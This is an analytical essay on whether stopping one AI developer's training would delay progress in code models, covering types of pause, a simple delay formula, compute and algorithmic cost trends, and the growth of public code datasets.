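# Would stopping one developer's training slow progress in AI code models?

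## What would it mean to stop one developer's training, and how is the effect measured?

A code model is an AI language model that writes, edits and tests software. Some code models answer one request at a time, while others work as agents that run commands, read the results and continue through a long task without a person watching each step. A few companies train the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2023, people have asked these companies to pause. A common reply is that one company's pause would make little difference because the others would soon reach the same point. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the company stops doing and which date one cares about.

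### How developers train code models

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous body of text and code from the fragments before it. The training software compares these predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar predictions slightly better. In the later stage, reinforcement learning on code, the model attempts programming tasks and receives a reward when automatic tests pass. A typical task resembles those in SWE-bench, a standard test that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes. The model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Code suits this kind of training in large part because nobody needs to grade the answers by hand.

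OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, was a 12-billion-parameter version of the company's language model GPT-3 with extra training on code. A commenter on *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a defence of such tools from that year, thought the training cost was negligible compared with the engineers' salaries. One programmer in the same discussion was won over by Copilot, GitHub's autocomplete tool built on Codex, when it wrote a function to find where two lines cross. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since tracked progress by estimating how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. By March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what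 its tests can measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and had since taken over most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The first claim slightly understates Codex's ability, but the second is true of Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

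### Four kinds of cut-off

A cut-off is any event that stops one developer's training, temporarily or permanently, whether the developer chooses it or someone else imposes it. People use the word "pause" for several different events, including one that doesn't stop any training.

The mildest way to stop training is to delay a single pretraining run, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that such a delay leaves the current models on sale. The company may also keep using its chips. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether it might use the time and computing power to further train models it had already pretrained. Six weeks is about a sixth of the nine months that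 Epoch AI, a research group, expects frontier training runs to last by around 2027. Epoch AI found that these runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and expects that runs longer than roughly nine months will make little economic sense.

Stopping all capabilities research is a much bigger step than postponing one training run. The developer then runs no pretraining, no reinforcement learning and none of the small experiments that improve the next model, though it can still serve customers and study safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's computing in which capabilities research takes 64% and serving customers 19%. The example shows how much can continue when only one run is postponed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, distinguishes the two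 steps for this reason. He thinks delaying a run while research continues would do little to slow progress, and would prefer a pause of AI research and development as a whole.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it. Its own engineers keep using the model, so their work may not slow at all. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. But rivals lose the chance to study the withheld model or to train their own models on its outputs (distillation).

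Finally, a developer can lose its chips, its data or its legal permission to train. The effect then depends on whether competitors gain what it lost. If a cloud provider cancels the developer's contract and rents the same chips to a competitor, the competitor speeds up, which wouldn't happen if a fire destroyed the chips. A court ruling on training data might bind one company or all of them, and it might have no effect on training at all. The blog post *An Informal Reminder* dismisses the idea that litigation will slow code models, pointing to The Stack, a public collection of three terabytes of permissively licensed source code. Amodei has proposed a law that would let the US government block a company's internal training as well as its commercial releases, and Lifland also wants the government to have this power.

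### Which date moves

A given level of ability, such as completing 40-hour programming tasks half the time, has at least three dates: when the first model with that ability exists, released or not; when customers can first buy access to one; and when someone first publishes an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Restricting one developer can change one of these dates without changing the others. For example, withholding a finished model delays when customers can buy access, but not when the model first existed. If a developer never publishes its parameters, stopping its training can delay the first open-weight model only by depriving other developers of what they would have learned from its work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an effect of this kind on Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models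 to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

For each date, we want to know the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the level arrives because of the cut-off. If the 40-hour model appears in June and would otherwise have appeared in April, the delay is two months. Nobody can observe the April date, so the delay has to be estimated from past gaps between developers or from forecasting models, and either method can be misleading.

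A developer's lead is the time between it reaching a level of ability and the next developer reaching it. In the passage of his November 2026 essay that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders mostly see release dates, so a company that delays releasing a finished model has a longer lead than it appears to have. A lead in months is also a poor measure of how far apart two models are in ability, because the pace of improvement changes. Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can handle used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The models of a developer three months ahead could therefore handle tasks about 35% longer than its rival's could at the old pace, and about 68% longer at the new one.

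### The argument that it would make little difference

Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a single lab that paused its frontier work "would accomplish little". Anthropic accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but expects that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wants. This view often appears alongside a separate claim about the harm to the company that pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus among AI leaders that no lab "can afford to pull the brake alone". That could be true even if the pause slowed the whole field by a year.

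Applied to code models, the argument about effects runs roughly as follows.

1. Computing gets cheaper, so a training run that only the leader can afford today will soon be within reach of others.
2. Code is public, so a developer that stops does not take the training material with it.
3. Rivals are close behind, so they will reach the leader's next level within months.
4. Rivals do not need the leader. They would make the same progress without its papers, its products or its former staff.
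5. Lost time is recovered, because a developer that resumes after a stop moves faster for a while and wins back some of the missing months.

From these it follows that any given level of ability arrives at nearly the same date with or without the cut-off.

Cheap computing and public code show that other developers could continue the work, but not how quickly, and they might take ten years. The argument that the delay would be small depends mostly on how close rivals are, because the gap between them and the stopped developer gives an estimate of the delay. Separately, if the developer resumed training and made up the lost time, the delay would be small even if it had led by several years. This does not apply to a developer that stops permanently.

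Rivals may be close to the leader because they build on its work. According to an essay in Lawfare, knowledge leaks so readily in AI that a leader's acceleration often speeds up its competitors too. The essay cites Google, which published the transformer architecture in 2017, after which OpenAI used it to take the lead. If this is the usual pattern, a short gap between first and second place is weak evidence that the second-place developer could progress without the leader.

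### A simple calculation

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. It is an illustration, with round numbers, and no forecast.

Let the leading developer be L months ahead of the runner-up, and let it stop for P months. Take a level of ability that the leader would have reached on some date after the stop begins. With the stop, the leader reaches it P months later than that date, and the runner-up reaches it L months later, as it would have anyway. The world gets the model from whichever arrives first, so

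delay = min(P, L).

Three corrections make this less crude. The leader may recover a share c of the lost time after it resumes, so that it arrives only (1 − c)P months late. The runner-up may lose s months because the leader's spillovers dry up, a spillover being any help that one developer's work gives to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that spillovers are real when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". And the runner-up may gain g months because customers, engineers or chips move over to it. Then

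delay = min((1 − c)P, L + s − g).

The table takes a lead of three months throughout, and sets c, s and g to zero unless it gives a value.

| The leader stops for | Assumptions | Leader arrives late by | Runner-up arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | none | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 weeks | c = 1/3 | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | none | 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |
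| 12 months | s = 2 months | 12 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| good | s = 2 months | never arrives | 5 months | 5 months |
| good | s = 2 months, g = 1 month | never arrives | 4 months | 4 months |

A six-week stop delays progress by at most six weeks, and the size of the delay depends only on how much of the lost time the leader makes up. Whether rivals depend on the leader hardly matters, because the leader resumes training before they pass it. For a twelve-month stop, catch-up no longer matters unless it is very large, and the delay depends on the size of the lead, the spillovers and the transferred resources. A permanent stop would delay progress by the same amount as a twelve-month one, because once the runner-up has passed the leader, stopping for longer makes the leader lose its position but doesn't slow progress any further.

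That last result is too simple, because s probably depends on P. A rival loses very little if it is cut off from six weeks of the leader's publications and products, but may lose a great deal if it is cut off from five years of them. Nobody has a good figure for s. *America First*, an essay on coordination between US labs, says it would be good to measure what proportion of each release by a non-US lab derives from what American models can publicly do. The formula can also give a negative result. If so many staff and chips move to the runner-up that g exceeds L + s, the level arrives sooner than it would have without the cut-off.

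The calculation also assumes that the runner-up keeps training. If it stops too, L becomes the lead over the nearest developer still training. On Amodei's figures, a two-year stop by one US company would delay progress by at most a few months, and a two-year stop by all US companies would delay it by at most 6 to 12 months. These limits don't account for lost spillovers.

Anthropic's own rules include something close to min(P, L). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers the case in which Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, "until and unless" it no longer believes that it has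 a significant lead. The commitment therefore expires after about L. Anthropic also promises a delay, whether or not it has a lead, if every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. That delay would last until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, the company says that it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not promise one.

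Now suppose the developer that stops is in third place. The leader keeps to its schedule except for the time it loses or gains from the stop, so P and L drop out and delay = s − g. The term s is now the time the leader loses without the third-place company's ideas, and g is the time it gains from that company's people and machines. If the leader had been getting two weeks' worth of ideas from that company, and gains a month by hiring its best engineers, the next level arrives two weeks early.

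A company that is third overall can still be first among those that publish their parameters, in which case it counts as the leader for the open-weight date and has a lead of its own. If the runner-up drops out, the leader's lead grows, so a later stop by the leader would cause a longer delay than it would have before.

### A shift in dates and a change of pace

The effects discussed so far are shifts in dates, where each later level of ability arrives a fixed number of months late and progress then continues at its old speed. When the rate of progress slows instead, the delay is longer for more distant levels. If models can handle 16-hour tasks today and that length doubles every four months, models for 64-hour tasks are 8 months away and models for 1,024-hour tasks are 24 months away. A three-month shift moves those dates to 11 and 27 months, while lengthening the doubling time to five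 months moves them to 10 and 30. Someone who compared the two after one year would see a larger effect from the shift, even though the slower rate causes longer delays at every level beyond the third doubling.

In the same policy, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as getting as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. If computing and algorithmic efficiency together multiply a developer's effective resources ninefold in a normal year, they would multiply them 81-fold at double the rate and threefold at half the rate. Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate. Similarly, removing a developer that employs a fifth of the world's AI researchers would not necessarily slow the field by a fifth.

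Much of the 2026 debate is about pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies to improve their models more slowly, but says this does not mean halting training. In his later essay he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Under the formula above, a single 60-day stop could never cause a delay of more than 60 days. The waiting period causes about twice that delay because it recurs with each new model. The delay is not longer because research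 continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Permanently stopping one developer's training might set its rivals back once, or by a growing amount. The formula treats s as a single loss, as if rivals missed one batch of ideas and then continued at their usual speed. If the stopped developer had been a steady source of new methods, its rivals would fall a little further behind their old schedule with each generation of models. A fixed s would then understate the delay, most of all for the levels of ability furthest off.

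## Does cheaper computing let others take the missing developer's place?

Repeating a training run gets cheaper every year because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic to reach the same ability. Both trends are fast, and the argument that a cut-off would make little difference starts from them. But falling prices help other companies match the stopped developer's last model much more than they help them build the model it would have trained next.

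### What a dollar of computing buys

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of the chips sold across 24 product lines by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is also a gain of about 49% a year.

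These figures use peak performance from specification sheets, so real training runs may gain less. They also don't show that computing is cheapest for some of the companies that already have the most of it. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay roughly the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. Based on Epoch AI's prices for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. An outsider would probably have paid more than Google did for the same chip.

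Most newcomers would have to rent chips, and rental prices rose in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described surge pricing in the rental market, including for Nvidia's H100, the chip buyers spent the most on in 2023 and 2024. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the chip market, gives two indexes of the hourly rental price of Nvidia's newer B200. From September to early December, one rose from $6.38 to $8.92 and the other from $5.52 to $6.62, so the same computing became 20% to 40% more expensive to rent.

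There were also signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in late November. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* thought some startups had rented too much. According to Sizov, however, the price indexes showed only a small, one-off fall when new export rules took effect. By early December, the spare capacity had not reversed the autumn's rise.

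Rents are going up even though chips are improving quickly, mostly because demand has grown even faster. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of computing is falling steeply, but usage is climbing so quickly that total spending keeps rising. Supply is also slow to expand. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A newcomer with a good chip design would still have to compete with them for both.

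The 49% trend is the better guide to a delay of several years. Over a few months, the price of the extra chips a rival needs could easily rise.

### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency, measured by how much computing a fixed level of ability requires, has improved faster than chips have. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The paper fitted a curve to these results to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means methods improved about 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Over the same period, growth in computing contributed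 more to performance than better methods did.

Later work has broadly supported the size of this estimate but changed its interpretation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale and found a rate that was higher than the earlier one but broadly consistent with it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the prices that people pay to run models. They found that the price of a fixed benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about a threefold annual gain to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and restricting the data to open-weight models, where competition leaves less room for profit.

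A second paper from some of the same researchers, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), suggests that the gains are less evenly spread. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular inventions, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Inventions they had not tested seemed to multiply that by less than ten. Together, these explain a gain of less than 100-fold, while earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023.

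Most of the missing improvement depended on the size of the run. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it displaced, grows with the amount of computing, from modest in a small training run to enormous in a large one. After allowing for this, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers.

A decade of research has improved the efficiency of small training runs much less than the headline rate of threefold a year suggests, and large runs have had most of the benefit. The rate therefore overstates the gains for a newcomer trying to replace a leading developer on a small budget. It also covers only pretraining. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly developers are improving reinforcement learning on code.

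### The price of using a model

Some discussions of cheap AI cite a much larger number. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

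This is the price of using an existing model, which can fall even as the cost of training one rises. A developer can spend more on training a small model, perhaps by distilling a larger one, so that each answer becomes cheaper to produce. Competition can also cut prices without making models cheaper to build. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies charge a premium for a new ability until others can match it. A reader of their article added that investors' money lets companies sell at a loss.

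The rate also varies with the task. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. None of the five tests behind the 13-fold figure involves writing software. *The Price of Progress* included software engineering, so its range of five- to tenfold is probably safer for code models. Even that range may be too high for long tasks. Another reader of the Epoch article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and that the cost of these may fall more slowly.

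A fall in the cost of running models does help with reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a code model makes many attempts at each task, because much of the computing goes into running the model. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers can use some of that capacity for these attempts. But someone still has to pay for pretraining first, and a 13-fold annual fall in the price of answers is no evidence that pretraining has become 13 times cheaper.

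### Old levels and new ones

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguished two effects of falling training costs on competition. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model to a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every organisation gets a better model for the money it already spends. Because the richest developers benefit from the performance effect too, they can reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older ones spread.

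*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the chips and energy used in each training run, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the run used up. By this measure, the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

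Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing for a training run. Over the next three years, chips improve by 49% a year and methods improve threefold a year. The table shows what different developers could do by the end of that period. Effective computing is the amount of computing the original methods would have needed to get the same result.

| Three years later, a developer | Cost | Effective computing, compared with the first run |
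|---|---|---|
| repeats the run with the old methods | $30 million | the same |
| matches the result with new methods | $1.1 million | the same |
| spends $100 million again | $100 million | about 90 times |
| spends a budget that grew 2.4-fold a year | $1.4 billion | about 1,200 times |

The first two rows show the access effect, but they depend on the rates assumed. If chips had improved by only 35% a year, near the bottom of Epoch's range, the repeat would cost $41 million and the match $1.5 million. The uncertainty about methods matters much more. With chips still improving by 49% a year, matching the old result could cost anywhere from $0.2 million to $5 million across the range given by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. These sums also leave out salaries, which don't fall by a third each year as the cost of computing does. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that staff cost tens of millions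 of dollars for models such as GPT-4, about as much as the chips.

Even so, if both rates held from 2021 to 2026, matching OpenAI's Codex would take about 1/1,800 of the original computing budget. Developers today don't need OpenAI's permission or money to train a model that good, so stopping one company's training could hardly prevent others from doing it.

The last two rows give the performance effect. The developer that spends $100 million again gets a far better model than before, but the one with the growing budget has almost 14 times as much effective computing, which is exactly the ratio of their budgets. Cheaper chips and better methods multiply both developers' effective computing by the same amount, so neither trend brings them closer together. The best model from the developer with the flat budget keeps improving, but at these rates it falls about four and a half months further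 behind the frontier each year.

If gains still depend on scale as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, the $1.4 billion run would benefit more from new methods than the $100 million run, and the ratio of their effective computing would exceed the ratio of their budgets.

### Who can pay for a frontier run

The leading developers' budgets have grown faster than 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show that the cost of a single training run has grown as quickly.

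OpenAI's spending gives some idea of how much final training runs cost compared with all the research behind them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. About half its computing in 2025 went to research and training, which suggests they cost around $8 billion. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and other work that preceded the final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, OpenAI's final runs cost less than about $4 billion in total. A company that wanted to take OpenAI's place would have to pay for the experiments too, unless it could learn their results some other way.

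Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025. It based its estimates on the developers' statements about electrical power where it could, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. The unit is one H100 chip, or the same computing power from newer chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
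|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either could have been first. With a million of these chips, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Repeating a frontier run from 2023 would by then have used only a small part of each of these companies' capacity.

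OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use, and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. If a developer stopped training, the owners would have considerable influence over who could replace it, because they decide who gets the machines next. They also have plenty of computing that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other purposes, so a large supply of suitable chips exists outside the five companies in the table. Some of it could move to frontier training if the owners found that more profitable than its current use.

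Many large firms and governments could pay for a $1.4 billion training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* tracks capital spending by five large cloud and data-centre companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Axios put AI investment by such companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. If these five accounted for all of it, the cost of the run would equal about four days of the average company's AI spending.

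A lasting position at the frontier costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre requires $38 billion up front. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so building that much capacity would cost about $72 billion. A developer can rent instead and spread the cost over years, but it then needs a cloud company willing to take the risk. Epoch AI expected even the five cloud companies' combined capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations during 2026. They can borrow to cover the difference, and Epoch AI concluded in a separate analysis of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

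Chinese developers are the most obvious candidates outside the group of five, but they face tighter limits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting abroad became harder in late 2026, when new rules restricted sales of advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese users, and lower prices don't help developers with chips they can't legally rent. Sizov quotes the head of one cloud company, who guessed that the rules might put about one gigawatt back on the market.

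So perhaps dozens of organisations could pay for one run costing about a billion dollars, if they could find the chips and the staff. On Epoch AI's figures, five developers had enough computing for a sustained programme at the end of 2025, and only some of those five produce the best models. Having more computing than another developer doesn't guarantee a better model. Anthropic used about two-thirds as much computing as OpenAI in December 2025, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Google DeepMind probably had more computing than Anthropic but had neither of the top two models.

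### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

The same rates give a rough idea of how long a rival would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the leader has k times the rival's budget, and the rival's effective computing grows by a factor of r each year, the time in years is

t = ln(k) / ln(r).

With better chips alone, r is 1.49. It rises to about 4.5 if methods also improve threefold, and to about 10.7 if the budget grows 2.4-fold a year as well.

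| Rival's budget, as a share of the leader's | Better chips only | Better chips and methods | Better chips and methods, and a growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 21 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| one fifth | 48 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| one tenth | 69 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| one hundredth | 139 months | 37 months | 23 months |

The calculation assumes that ability depends only on effective computing, but the comparison between Anthropic and Google shows that this is wrong. It also assumes that rivals get new methods as soon as the leader would have. But it does separate the effect of cheaper chips from everything else. If only chips improved, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost six years to match the leader's last model, which is a long delay in a field where models' abilities change noticeably within months.

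Suppose OpenAI stopped and Google DeepMind took its place. On the median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had only 1.1 times as much computing as Google. With growing budgets, Google would need about 15 days to make up the difference, or about 18 if chips stopped getting cheaper. A replacement at the frontier could come quickly because companies like Google already have large budgets, and future falls in chip prices would make almost no difference.

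The price of chips matters more to an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's budget and no prospect of raising it. Such a company would match the leader's last model in about 37 months if both chips and methods improved, and in about 50 months if only methods did. Cheaper hardware therefore helps explain this kind of replacement, in which a later, cheaper model reaches a level that someone else reached first. It can determine when smaller companies and universities are able to train their own code models, including open-weight ones. Better methods still save more time than better chips, but an outsider benefits from them only if it can find them in publications, learn them from people who know them or work them out itself.

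## Is public code enough to train a strong code model?

Public code is enough for most of pretraining. Anyone can download far more of it than OpenAI had for Codex, and it stays available whichever developer stops training. For reinforcement learning on code, a developer also needs programming tasks with working automatic tests. Researchers have published tens of thousands of such tasks, but most are small, and companies have material that rivals can't download, such as their customers' sessions.

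### From Codex's data to The Stack v3

In May 2020, OpenAI collected Codex's training data from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. The data came from 54 million public repositories, or project folders (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). OpenAI kept only the Python files and removed those that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. It didn't release the dataset, but anyone else could collect public code from GitHub too.

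EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, gathered public code on a smaller scale for *The Pile*, a general collection of text for training language models (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). They took GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars and left out files over 100 kB, most of which were repetitive. That gave them 631 GiB of code. They kept a random 95 GiB to limit the size of *The Pile* and left quality filtering for later.

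The Stack, from 2022, was much larger and made specifically for code models. It came from BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and the software company ServiceNow. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (*The Stack*, 2022) took 221 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and spent a couple of months downloading what they could. They got 137 million repositories, and only about a tenth of the files in them were unique. They kept code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, and left out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived software to carry the same licence. This gave them 3.1 TB in 30 programming languages, which fell to 1.5 TB after they removed near-duplicates.

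Kocetkov and colleagues then trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on only the Python code. Models trained on permissively licensed code alone matched the results OpenAI had reported for a Codex model of similar size, and adding code under other licences made them much better. So 16 months after OpenAI described Codex, OpenAI's private dataset no longer gave it an advantage, at least for small models. By 2023, BigCode had a larger model about as good as the first one behind Copilot, according to *StarCoder* (2023).

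For the second version of The Stack, BigCode worked with Software Heritage, a non-profit that aims to preserve all published source code. BigCode still excluded copyleft code but began to admit files for which its software found no licence (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2: The Next Generation*).

Hugging Face made the third version, *The Stack v3*, itself by copying GitHub directly up to August 2025. It includes the full collection, from 224 million repositories, and a smaller set that is ready for training. The table compares the training sets. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a few characters long, that a model reads and predicts. The size for the first version comes from a 2025 survey of the field, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*.

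| Collection | Code up to | Training set | Languages | Licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (private) | 2020 | 159 GB | Python only | undisclosed |
| The Pile, GitHub part | 2020 | 102 GB (95 GiB) | many | no filter described |
| The Stack v1 | 2022 | 783 GB, about 200 billion tokens | 86 | permissive |
| The Stack v2 | 2023 | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens | 619 | permissive, or none found |
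| The Stack v3 | 2025 | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens | 713 | permissive, or none found |

According to Hugging Face, the raw collection grew by about 70% between the second version and the third, from 67.5 TB to 113.7 TB, while the training set grew ninefold in tokens. Most of the training set's growth must therefore come from keeping more of the code already collected. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article about the release, attributes this partly to a bug that removed more files from the second version than its creators intended.

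### The worry that code would run out

In early 2022, it looked as if developers might soon run out of public code. In *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, Michaël Trazzi reported a talk in which Jared Kaplan, one of the researchers behind Codex, estimated that GitHub held about 50 billion tokens of Python after removing duplicates. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text.

Codex had probably used nearly all of that Python already. GPT-3's scheme for splitting text into tokens produces about 0.44 tokens per byte on the code in The Pile, and OpenAI changed the scheme for Codex so that it needed about 30% fewer. At that rate, Codex's 159 GB came to roughly 49 billion tokens. OpenAI trained the model on 100 billion, so training must have covered the collection about twice.

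DeepMind's Chinchilla study, also from 2022, found that training data should grow in proportion to model size, which people usually summarise as 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 50 billion tokens would suit a model of 2.5 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of Codex. Trazzi concluded that a shortage of data would soon hold code models back, though he thought altering existing examples or transferring skills from other data might make up for the shortage.

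Developers got round this limit by training on more programming languages and on text about code. The training set of The Stack v2 has 192 GB of Python, only a fifth more than Codex had, but it also has 1.7 TB in other languages and formats. Lozhkov and colleagues added bug reports, code reviews, documentation and mathematics, which brought their total to more than 900 billion unique tokens. It isn't clear how much adding such text helps. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3, which had already been trained on a lot of English text, made Codex train faster but didn't improve its final performance. They suspected this was because their Python dataset was so large.

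Developers also used the same data more than once. BigCode trained its StarCoder2 models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens by going through the collection up to five times. Some code is now synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it for training. *OctoLong* (2026) lists among its sources 1.9 million synthetic samples from the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

The Stack v3's training set is about 100 times Kaplan's figure, although he counted only Python. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that AI models had written or helped write a substantial amount of the code on GitHub by 2025, so some of the newer code is less independent than it looks. Still, a lack of code is unlikely to stop a developer with enough computing power from pretraining a good code model.

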